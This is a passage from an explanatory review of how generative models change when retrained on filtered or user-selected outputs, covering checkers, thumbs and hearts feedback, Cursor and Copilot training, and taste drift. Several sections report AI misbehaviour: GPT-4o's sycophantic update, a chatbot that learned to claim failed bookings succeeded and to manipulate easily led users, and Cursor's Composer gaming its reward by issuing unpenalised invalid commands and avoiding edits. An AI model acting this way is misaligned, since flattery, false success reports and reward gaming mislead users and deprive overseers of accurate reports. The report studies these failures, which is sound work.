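Dohmatob and colleagues use this theory to explain conflicting results in mathematical reasoning. On AIME 2024, an American school competition, the base model Qwen2.5-32B solved 16.5% of the problems. Training on 59,000 worked solutions raised this to 53.3%, but training on only 1,000 selected from them raised it to 56.7%. On the hardest AIME questions, however, accuracy rose with the number of examples, from 28.4% with 1,000 to 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with one million. They argue that the base model is strong on typical problems and weak on the hardest ones. The figures fit the theory but do not prove it, because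 they come from different projects with different data.

The confidence reward in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment in effect keeps easy examples. This can be right for a classifier that learns from poor labels, because a few clear cases of each class may be enough to find the boundary between classes. But a generator also copies how often each kind of example appears, so the same rule distorts its output.

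In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Dohmatob and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image classifier on labels it had produced. Accuracy fell when they used every example and held steady when they kept only hard examples with valid labels.

### The case for filters

The case for filtering is strongest where a checker can establish whether an output is correct. In mathematics a program can compare a result with a known answer or check a proof, and in programming it can run the code. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. In 64 attempts, it has a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once. A perfect checker finds the correct attempts, and the next model learns only from those. The old model could already produce a correct solution but could not reliably distinguish it from its mistakes, so the checker adds information the model lacked.

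*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) measured the effect on arithmetic. A model trained on 10 million unchecked answers from an earlier model did worse than the earlier model, despite having 50 times as much training data. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the earlier one once the checker scored about 0.6, on a scale from 0.5 for random selection to 1 for a perfect checker.

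A checker's small error rate matters more on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 5% of the time, 72% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right once in 1,000 attempts, only 5% are. An owner who used this checker to choose training examples from the model's hardest problems would train it mostly on wrong answers that passed the check.

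The checker also has to test the right thing. Zhang and colleagues found that a public pipeline for filtering code kept deliberately faulty programs almost as often as real ones, because it checks form, not logic. Language models were also unreliable checkers. When six of them looked for errors in the faulty material using the same criteria as human annotators, their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.92.

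Even a perfect checker can change the mix of problems in the training data. If an owner keeps every correct answer, a problem the model solves 90% of the time supplies 18 times as many examples as one it solves 5% of the time. The data shift towards easy problems, much as the pictures shifted towards easily recognised classes. The owner can avoid this by keeping the same number of correct answers for each problem, provided the model solves each one at least occasionally.

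An owner can also select for variety. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues start with one random image and repeatedly add the candidate that differs most from all those already chosen. They tested this filter in loops that keep all earlier images but train on a subset of fixed size. In one test, the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) after eight rounds was 44.7 with the filter and 75.7 with random selection. The filter also picked out human data without any labels. On photographs of faces, 65% of the images it chose in the eighth round were real, compared with 12.5% under random selection, because the generated images were tightly clustered and the real ones lay further apart. The team warns that the method can go too far and spread the training data out more and more. A badly malformed picture also differs greatly from all the others, so an owner who selects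 for variety still needs to check quality.

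## What users' choices favour

An owner can test its filter on sample pages and replace it if the results look wrong. The public's reward, r_P, is harder to examine, because it shows only in what users do with the outputs they get. Four kinds of act matter most, and each leaves a different record:

| Act | What it records | Who does it | Route to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a reply | A verdict on one reply | The few users who bother | Direct, through the company that runs the model |
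| Accepting suggested code | Whether the user took the suggestion, and sometimes whether they kept it | Nearly everyone who uses the tool | Mostly direct |
| Enlarging one picture of four | The winner of a pool | Users who want that picture | Direct, or through others who download a public channel |
| Posting an output | Only the posted output | Users who publish | Later collection from the web |

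Users who pick a picture from a grid are choosing among several outputs, while rating or posting is closer to keeping or ignoring each output separately.

Some routes from users' choices to training data preserve more information than others. A company that records ratings also has the replies nobody rated, and a coding tool records the suggestions users reject, so models can be trained on the outputs users passed over as well as the ones they chose. Outputs that users post online come without the alternatives they rejected, and may be used to train other companies' models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* describes how web-scale datasets such as LAION-5B can link models in this way.

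The direct route also gives the owner more power than two-stage selection does, because a company that trains on ratings decides how much they count. r_P therefore becomes one part of r_O.

### Thumbs and the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

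The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish the new signal's weight or a test of the ratings alone, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

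The release checks failed partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' reactions. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

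A small example shows why such a test can miss the problem. Suppose frank replies help 80% of the people who get them and flattering ones help 40%, but users give a thumbs-up to 4% of frank replies and 6% of flattering ones. If each new model learns only from replies with a thumbs-up, the odds of a flattering reply grow by half each round. After ten rounds, the share of replies that are flattering rises from 10% to 86.5%, and the share of people helped falls from 76% to 45%. The approval rate, however, climbs from 4.2% to 5.7%, so each new model would beat the one before it in an A/B test.

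### Hearts at Meta

Meta's paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training on the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The team trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million replies, a tenth of which had one. They then trained versions of Llama 3 70B with this reward model and two others, for helpfulness and safety, using the best of four answers to each prompt.

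Each version in the live test answered at least a million prompts:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the smaller gain is uncertain even with a million prompts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19% for the 9.7% increase, and from about 19% to 37% for the 28% increase.

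Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one, a selection weight of 2. Two rounds of training only on hearted replies would raise the share of messages with "bye" from 0.72% to about 2.9%, close to the share the most heavily weighted version reached. That version sometimes answered unclear messages with one farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and became more cheerful in tone, with more exclamation marks.

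Users also rarely reward a refusal, so the reward model penalised refusals even when they were appropriate. Filtering the training data to correct this barely helped. The team relied on the separate safety reward instead, but safety scores still fell somewhat. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies.

Each of the three reward models had its own set of prompts, which resembles mixed selection. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only for replies that already score high on helpfulness. That would be closer to two-stage selection, in which a cheerful goodbye in the middle of a conversation would fail the first stage.

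### Accepted and rejected code

Programmers accept or reject suggestions all day, so coding tools collect far more feedback per user than chatbots do. Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor, suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day and explained how Cursor trains it on users' responses.

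In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. It could not learn this restraint from accepted suggestions alone. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together, these changes imply about 1% more accepted suggestions, so programmers benefited mainly from having fewer bad ones to reject.

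Releasing a version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so the loop can run at least a dozen times a day, though each round changes the model only slightly.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the company can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

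The model also learned two habits that did not reflect what users wanted, because some of its responses went unpenalised. At first, the team discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, such as one for reading files. Since these commands carried no penalty, the model began to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. The reward also depended partly on the edits the model made, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. It made fewer and fewer edits until the team changed the reward.

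GitHub's experience with its coding assistant Copilot shows that what a model learns depends on which user actions its owner counts. GitHub optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. *The road to better completions* (October 2025) explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and keep, and a newer model raised that figure by 20%. However, rewarding length in an early version of the training led to longer suggestions padded with too many comments.

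In these projects, users' choices mainly decided which model GitHub released. For suggestions of the next edit, GitHub trained on editing sessions recorded by internal volunteers and on grades from a large language model. It then tried the most promising candidates on a small share of real requests. Nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the May 2025 model before one succeeded in November. The last column of the table multiplies the two before it, on the assumption that the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown:

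| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

An owner would have kept the May model to maximise accepted suggestions, or chosen the November model to reduce interruptions. Some developers told GitHub that the tool interrupted them too readily, while others wanted suggestions sooner.

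Copilot users' choices have since become training data. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April 2026 the company would train on data from individual users' sessions unless they opted out. The data include the suggestions users accept or modify and the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings they give. GitHub had already trained on Microsoft employees' sessions and reported higher acceptance rates in several programming languages.

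### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Companies can't ethically test how far a chatbot would go to win approval from vulnerable people, so researchers have simulated the users. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models acting as users.

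In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed, and the user could not see the failure. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence gave better ratings to replies that encouraged them, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. In a third, it learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. The original model had gone through safety training and behaved well in most settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

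The tactics survived even when only 2% of users responded to them. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from the conversation and treated the others normally. This is less surprising given the selection formula, in which selection works separately for each prompt. When a prompt shows that the user is easily led, nearly all the ratings for replies to such prompts come from easily led users. The other 98% of users never see these replies, so they cannot give them low ratings.

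Such users were easy to spot in the simulation because their descriptions included traits that implied gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues also call the feedback in one of their settings unrealistic. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how often real users reward manipulation, but they show how a model can respond if some do.

The team used language models to judge conversations and removed the problematic ones from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation. Manipulation that pleases the user and that the judge misses can still be selected for training. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no increase in either.

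### A preference for typical text

Raters can also make a model's outputs less varied, even if they don't want flattery or anything harmful. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people favour familiar, predictable text, and calls this typicality bias. It cites psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust what is easy to read.

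To measure the bias, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The team modelled the raters' reward as

r(x) = u(x) + a · log p_0(x),

where u(x) is the answer's real usefulness and p_0(x) is the probability that a base model, one without preference training, gives to it. If typicality made no difference, a would be zero. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07. The more typical answers may also have been clearer or better organised, which a correctness score doesn't capture. The raters were annotators, too, so the figures may not carry over to users who share or keep outputs.

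Even a small bias of this kind undermines a reassuring part of the convergence theorem, that equally good outputs keep their original proportions. If typicality adds to the reward, two equally useful outputs no longer tie unless they were equally common at the start. After RLHF with a penalty of strength β, the probabilities of equally useful answers are proportional to

p_0(x)^(1 + a/β).

If one joke is twice as likely as another, it becomes four times as likely when a equals β, and 64 times as likely when a is five times β. The measured values of a can't be used directly in this formula, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimated them from log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer.

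Repeated selection from very large pools has the same effect, with an exponent of 1 + a·t after t rounds. With a = 0.1, a 60–40 split between two equally good styles becomes 69–31 after ten rounds and 92–8 after fifty. Collecting more ratings would not help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of raters' preferences can preserve their bias towards conventional answers. But the paper also finds that variety is not always lost. With some models and datasets, outputs were more varied than the texts they should match, and ordinary fine-tuning could correct either too little or too much variety.

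Much of the variety also survives inside the trained model. *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for five answers with their probabilities instead of one. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers to a question, without probabilities. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93% of the possible answers and the request with probabilities covered 87%. In a second format, the figures were 76% and 78%.

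Such prompts affect the next model only if people use them. Someone who asks for one joke gets a typical joke and can post only that. Human-written data may also become less varied. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) mentions the concern that repeated exposure to similar outputs could make people think more alike. If so, fresh human data would be a weaker remedy than the theory assumes.

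### Active users and absent users

A reward learned from users' choices gives most weight to the people who choose most often. If a tenth of users rate 2% of the replies they get and the rest rate 0.1%, the active tenth supplies 69% of the ratings. If these active users prefer longer or warmer replies, the chatbot's replies become longer or warmer for everyone.

Meta's users tended to give hearts in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The model versions trained on those hearts gained most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Someone who asks for a train time probably gives no heart, even when satisfied with the answer. GitHub's new training data have a different gap, because the company excludes everyone on its business and enterprise plans. Programmers in large organisations may so have less influence on Copilot than hobbyists and freelancers.

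People who stop using a model no longer contribute to the data. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, simulated this with two groups, one of which the model serves less well. That group's share of the prompts fell in every round, as if its members were leaving. In this loop, users' choices determine which questions enter the data rather than which answers do.

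In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B learned to continue news articles while the share of prompts from left-leaning articles shrank. The team measured how often the model gave a balanced set of articles a right-leaning continuation. When each round further trained the previous model on that model's outputs, this rate rose from 56% to 71% in three rounds. With real articles in the same changing proportions, it rose only to 60%. The changing mix of users therefore accounts for about a quarter of the increase, and the model's own outputs for the rest. When the team instead restarted from the base model in each round, the rate reached 65% with model outputs and 61% with real articles.

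Fairness measures can mislead in such a loop. In a test with easy and hard mathematics problems, the gap in accuracy between the two groups narrowed, but overall accuracy also fell. An owner who tracked only the gap would have seen an improvement. Wang and colleagues chose the rate at which users left, so their results show what happens if badly served users leave but don't measure how quickly real users leave.

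### Whether users know best

The best argument for learning from users is that nobody else has their goals or sees their situation. Han and colleagues point out that paid annotators follow guidelines that may not match what ordinary users care about. The team at Cursor adds that a model can exploit a simulated test more easily than it can fool people trying to get work done. In their view, if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

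That condition holds better for some choices than for others. Williams and colleagues list several reasons why feedback can go wrong without any bad intent: people like to have their views confirmed, they judge before the consequences appear, and they can't see everything the system did. A programmer can run a suggested function within minutes, but someone who takes flattering advice about leaving a job may need a year to learn whether it was good. A traveller given a false booking confirmation gives it a thumbs-up and discovers the problem only at the airport. Users' immediate choices are therefore good evidence of an output's quality when results show quickly, but not for much personal advice.

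Owners can wait longer before they count a user's choice. GitHub did this when it switched from counting accepted characters to counting retained ones, and Cursor does it by measuring whether edits stay in the code. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But later signals are scarcer and harder to trace to a particular reply. Meta's team found very long-term outcomes, such as whether a user keeps coming back, much harder to predict.

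Whether users come back is also an imperfect measure of whether a chatbot benefits them. At Meta, an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day replies that got a heart went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and people who arrive enthusiastic may both give more hearts and stay longer. Even if hearts perfectly predicted which users come back, that would not show that those users benefit, since a person can return daily to a chatbot that does them no good.

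This doesn't show that owners are better judges than users in general. In the GPT-4o case, a few expert testers noticed something that the A/B test didn't show, but testers have their own tastes, and OpenAI concedes that no single default can suit 500 million weekly users. Letting users choose among several personalities, as the company proposed, avoids some of the conflict between their preferences, but it doesn't help users who prefer the flattering one.

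### What nobody has measured

No one knows how much of the output that users keep or share returns to training. Liapis and Panagopoulos separate four steps: a model generates text, people select some of it, others adopt it, and part of it persists. Most of the estimates they collect cover text that people had already decided to use. For example, language models may have substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text of peer reviews at several AI conferences in 2023–2024, and helped write about 14% of the text of United Nations press releases by late 2024.

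Such figures can't be used to calculate a selection weight, because nobody outside the companies knows what users discarded. If a quarter of the chatbot poems on the web rhyme, users may strongly prefer rhyme, if only a tenth of all the poems chatbots wrote rhymed, or have no preference, if a quarter did. A posted output can influence a model only if a crawler collects it and it passes an owner's filter, and the share that does so is also unknown.

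The companies publish little of what they know about the direct use of users' choices. OpenAI has not said how much weight the thumbs ratings had, and GitHub made its announcement before anyone could count how many users would opt out. Wang and colleagues used a simulation because they could not get preference data from live systems. The companies report approval, acceptance or retention before and after an update, but not how varied the outputs were, so their accounts cannot show whether a deployed model is narrowing as the convergence theorem predicts.

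## When tastes drift, choosers cheat or models share data

The convergence theorem of Ferbach and colleagues assumes that users' tastes don't change, that every pick reflects what users really like, and that the model doesn't learn from other models' outputs. Commercial products can break all three assumptions. Most of the theory about what happens when they fail comes from one group at Ohio State University, which has studied each case separately.

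### Evidence that outputs change people

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about social issues with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

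AI output can also change simple perceptual judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They switched in 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. The AI was biased, and participants' own judgements became more biased after they worked with it.

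Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a similar influence on writing. Extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. Models also changed the meaning of older human essays when the researchers asked them only to correct the grammar. Fresh human data may therefore already carry a model's habits if people wrote it with the model's help.

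Evidence from everyday use is less clear. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new versions of GPT came out, but also some increases over time.

These studies make it plausible that users' tastes shift toward a model's outputs, but they measure opinions, judgements and writing, not how quickly people start to pick the kind of output they see most often. People can also tire of a style they see everywhere, which would make them choose it less.

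### When tastes follow the model

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* gives each output x a list of features φ(x), such as how much it looks like a painting or a photograph. Users' tastes in round t form a list w_t of the same length, and the reward is the match between the two lists, r_t(x) = w_t · φ(x). Each round first updates the model and then the tastes:

p_{t+1}(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · p_t(x) · H_t(x)

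w_{t+1} = (1 − δ) · w_t + δ · (average features of the new model's outputs).

The first line is the mixed update with a fresh share α, except that the selection weight H_t now depends on current tastes. In the second line, δ is the drift rate, so at δ = 0.1 tastes move a tenth of the way towards the model's average output each round.

Suppose a model produces 80% paintings and 20% photographs, and users slightly prefer photographs, with a reward gap of 0.1. There is no fresh data, pools are very large and paintings and photographs have no features in common. The table compares fixed tastes with tastes that drift at a rate of 0.1:

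| Round | Paintings, fixed tastes | Paintings, drifting tastes | Reward lead of paintings, drifting tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% | −0.10 |
| 2 | 77% | 78% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 71% | 82% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 60% | 95% | 0.44 |
| 20 | 35% | 99.99% | 0.80 |

Photographs slowly take over when users' tastes are fixed, as the convergence theorem predicts. If tastes drift, users see so many paintings that they come to prefer them within two rounds. They then select more paintings, which strengthens the preference. The same users would have ended up with photographs if paintings had made up less than about 60% of the first model's output.

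In a closed loop, any output with distinct features can win permanently in this way. Outputs with identical features are an exception because they always have equal rewards. The paper calls a permanent win "winner lock-in" and proves that it happens for outputs with a large early lead. In the example, the proof would require the winner to start with more than 87.5% of the outputs and users' tastes to match it closely already. The paintings won without meeting either condition, so lock-in can happen more easily than the theorem requires.

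Lock-in would be hard to detect by measuring users' satisfaction. At the end of the example, users get exactly what they like, and their average reward is as high as possible. Only a record of their earlier tastes would show that they had once preferred photographs.

### How fresh data leads to a single outcome

Fresh data weakens both parts of this feedback. It pulls the model towards the same reference distribution in every round, and indirectly pulls users' tastes towards it too. The paper proves that with enough fresh data, any two starting points get closer in every round until they reach the same final model and tastes.

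The proof limits how far one round can increase the difference between two starting points. Selection can magnify a difference in output distributions by at most L_p, and it can turn a difference in tastes into a difference in outputs at most L_w times as large. Only the selected share 1 − α passes these differences on, so a single outcome follows if

(1 − α) · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1,

where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ). Here τ again sets how decisively users choose. The condition is extremely strict. It requires 99.7% fresh data at τ = 1. At τ = 5, the value in most of the paper's experiments, fewer than one training example in ten billion could be a selected output.

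Much less is enough in simple cases. Take paintings and photographs again, with equal amounts of both in the fresh data and very large pools. Near an even split, selection preserves a small lead and, once tastes have caught up, adds τ/2 times that lead. Each round therefore multiplies the lead by (1 − α)(1 + τ/2). The lead dies out if this factor is below 1, which requires

α > τ / (2 + τ).

This comes to 33% fresh data at τ = 1 and 71% at τ = 5. With fixed tastes and very large pools, any positive share of fresh data would lead to a single outcome in this example, so the drift in tastes creates the threshold. Below it, the outcome depends on where the model started. At τ = 5 and 50% fresh data, for example, the model settles at either 73% paintings or 73% photographs.

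### Choosing which fresh data to buy

Since the fresh data determines the final mixture, a developer can use it to protect outputs that would otherwise become rare. The developer sets a minimum share for each protected kind of output, estimates what a human-made example of each kind costs, and looks for the cheapest fresh data that meets all the minimums.

The exact problem is hard because the final distribution has no simple formula, so the paper's method assumes the worst case, in which the selected outputs contribute as little as possible to each protected kind. If they contain no frogs, for example, fresh data must supply every frog. With 33% fresh data, a minimum of 8% frogs overall then requires frogs to make up 8/33, or about 24%, of the fresh data. With perfect learning, this guarantee holds even if the strict condition for a single outcome does not. Under the worst-case assumption,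 finding the cheapest mixture for a given fresh share is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The method repeats this for many fresh shares and keeps the cheapest result.

The team tested it on CIFAR-10, with users who initially preferred airplanes and a minimum of 8% each for frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Examples of these four classes cost 25 to 30 units each, while the others cost between 1 and 16. The table shows the shares after 20 rounds:

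| Fresh data | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, all classes equal | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 41,000 |
| 80%, all classes equal | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% | 65,600 |
| 33%, chosen by the method | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% | 44,043 |

The chosen mixture met every minimum at two thirds the cost of the equal mixture that also met them. An equal mixture with about 67% fresh data might have barely met them too, at a cost of around 55,000, so the real saving may be smaller. In a second test, with minimums of 5% to 15%, the method again met all four.

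Each round trains on 5,000 images, so 8% is 400 images. Buying 400 of each protected class costs 44,000 regardless of the share of fresh data, and the rest of the money goes on the cheapest filler. As a result, the chosen fresh data included some automobiles but no airplanes, birds, cats, deer or dogs. Under the theory, any of these missing classes that users don't favour will disappear, so a developer has to list every class worth keeping.

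### Experiments with drifting tastes

Without fresh data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the CIFAR-10 model's images to more than 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred airplanes. When users initially preferred cats, cats took over. An older type of image generator shifted more slowly, reaching 58% to 59% airplanes after ten rounds in each of three runs, partly because its pictures became blurry and harder for the classifier to recognise. With 50% fresh data, the share of airplanes in the main experiment levelled off at around half.

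With 90% fresh data, both starting preferences led to nearly equal shares for all ten classes. The paper presents this as evidence that both starts lead to a single outcome, but tastes had little time to change. The drift rate was 0.01, so after 20 rounds users kept 82% of their original tastes. Even with fixed tastes, the theory would predict about 19% for the favoured class, not far from an equal share of 10%. The two runs probably looked alike because the selected outputs made up only a tenth of the training data. Because tastes changed so little, the takeovers by airplanes and cats mostly repeat the known result for fixed tastes.

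When tastes drifted faster, at a rate of 0.3, users who initially preferred airplanes became less choosy at first, because the early model produced all ten classes equally often. Airplanes therefore took over more slowly. As they became more common, users' tastes drifted back towards them.

The team also retrained GPT-2 on AG News, a collection of news texts on four topics. When users preferred sports and there was no fresh data, sports made up more than 90% of the outputs by the tenth round. But GPT-2 learned poorly from its training mixture. Even when it trained only on equal amounts of all four topics, its outputs were uneven, and world news reached 37.5% of the level the theory predicted.

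The team compensated for this by aiming for 40% world news in the calculation to guarantee 15% in the model's output. World news then made up 44% of the fresh data, and fresh data made up 90% of each training set, but the model produced only 14.0% world news. When the fresh data was divided equally among topics and its share of the training set stayed the same, the model produced 12.0%. A developer would therefore have to measure how closely a model reproduces its data before relying on this method.

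### Dishonest choosers

Some people may pick outputs for reasons other than liking them, for example because a competitor pays them to. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* models a share c of all picks as coming from such people, who follow their own reward s(x) instead of the honest users' reward r(x). This is mixed selection with honest and dishonest users in place of the owner and the public.

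For very large pools, one round without fresh data changes the average number of honest users' raffle tickets by

(1 − c) · Var[e^r] / E[e^r] + c · Cov[e^r, e^s] / E[e^s].

The first term is the usual gain from honest selection. The second depends on the covariance between the two groups' tickets, which is positive if dishonest users tend to favour the outputs that honest users like. The paper proves similar bounds for smaller pools. If the covariance never becomes negative, the average keeps rising and the model still reaches the honest users' favourites. When the dishonest users click at random, the covariance is zero, so they slow the process but don't change where it ends.

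If the covariance is negative, the guarantee fails, although the result may still be good. Suppose honest users want attractive pictures, but 20% of the picks come from people who want a company's logo to appear. Suppose also that attractiveness and logos are unrelated at first. After one round, the covariance is negative because some pictures were picked for their looks and others for their logo. But attractive pictures with a logo do best with both groups and eventually take over, so honest users get pictures they like as much as possible, all with a logo.

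Directly opposed aims are more damaging. Suppose honest users pick A over B 73% of the time, while dishonest users always pick B. When users choose between pairs of outputs, B takes over if dishonest users make more than about 32% of the picks, and disappears if they make fewer. With very large pools, dishonest users have some lasting influence however few picks they make, because larger pools protect minority tastes, including theirs. If they make 20% of the picks, the model settles at 68% A and 32% B.

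In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, honest users liked airplanes best, automobiles second and trucks least. Each round kept 25,000 of 50,000 generated images. When the team altered 20% of the comparisons at random, the model followed these preferences less closely. It still produced a fair number of airplanes and automobiles, but the average reward fluctuated and results varied widely between runs. When the team altered a targeted 20%, the model produced mostly horses, ships and trucks, which were among the least popular classes. CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, gave the same kind of result.

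The altered fifth of the comparisons thus had more influence than the example with A and B suggests. One likely reason is that they were used to train a reward model rather than added to the dataset as individual picks. The reward model then made all the selections, so errors in a fifth of the comparisons could affect how it scored every image. An owner who trains a filter on users' choices faces the same risk.

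Adding real data did not solve the problem. It brought the class shares closer to those of the real images, but not closer to what honest users preferred. This is what the mixed update implies, because CIFAR-10 contains no more airplanes than trucks. The paper's lower bound on the average number of honest users' tickets is

E_ref[e^r] + (c/α) · (lowest covariance in any round).

So if the covariance is negative, the model can end up worse for honest users than the human data alone, though a larger share α of fresh data limits the harm.

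Removing unusual choices from the data is another possible defence. According to the paper, this can also remove the real preferences of minorities, whose choices look just as unusual as dishonest ones.

### Two models that train on each other's outputs

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* studies two models that each train on human data, unselected outputs and user-selected outputs. Some of these outputs come from the other model. The paper measures a model's alignment by its average reward on a chosen set of test inputs. It then examines the long-run effects of training one model on slightly more user-selected outputs. *Self-influence* is the effect on that model's own alignment, and *cross-influence* is the effect on the other model's.

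These results need stronger assumptions than those on drifting tastes or dishonest choosers, which mainly assume perfect learning. Each model's loss must be strongly convex in its parameters, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola and so has a single lowest point. Neural network losses generally lack this property. The proof that both models settle at one stable point also requires human data to make up a large enough share of each model's training data. Above that share, alignment differs from what training on human data alone would produce by an amount at most proportional to the share of synthetic data.

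If h is the share of selected data, the self-influence is

∇J · (S g) / (1 − h).

The vector g is the direction in which the selected data alone would push the model's parameters, and ∇J is the direction that improves alignment fastest. The matrix S converts a push into its long-run effect, including feedback through the other model. For the cross-influence, another matrix maps the push to the other model's parameters.

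More selection can lower a model's own alignment in two ways. First, the selected data may include outputs that the other model's users chose to suit a conflicting taste, so that the push g points in the wrong direction. Second, even when g points in a helpful direction, the other model's response can lower the first model's alignment.

For example, suppose a caption writer and an image generator train on each other's outputs. Users of the caption writer want vivid captions, and the ones they pick tend to be less accurate. A little more selection directly raises vividness by 1 unit and lowers accuracy by 1 unit. The image generator then learns from less accurate captions and draws muddled pictures. For each unit of accuracy lost, the next captions lose another half unit of accuracy and 0.8 units of vividness. Selection keeps applying the same direct push in every round:

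| Exchanges between the models | Change in vividness | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | +0.2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −1.75 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −1.88 |
| Very many | −0.6 | −2.0 |

Users end up with duller captions because they selected more strongly for vivid ones. A test right after the first round of training would have shown an improvement.

In the paper's own example, a direct gain of 1 similarly turns into a long-run loss of 0.5. However, its two models would never settle, because one pattern of changes reverses direction and grows by 64% with each exchange. The example therefore falls outside the paper's theorem. The captions do settle, because each exchange passes on only half of the lost accuracy.

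### Experiments with two models

In one simulation with two linked, simple statistical models, more selection for one model improved that model whether the link was weak or strong. It helped the other model when the link was weak but harmed it when the link was strong.

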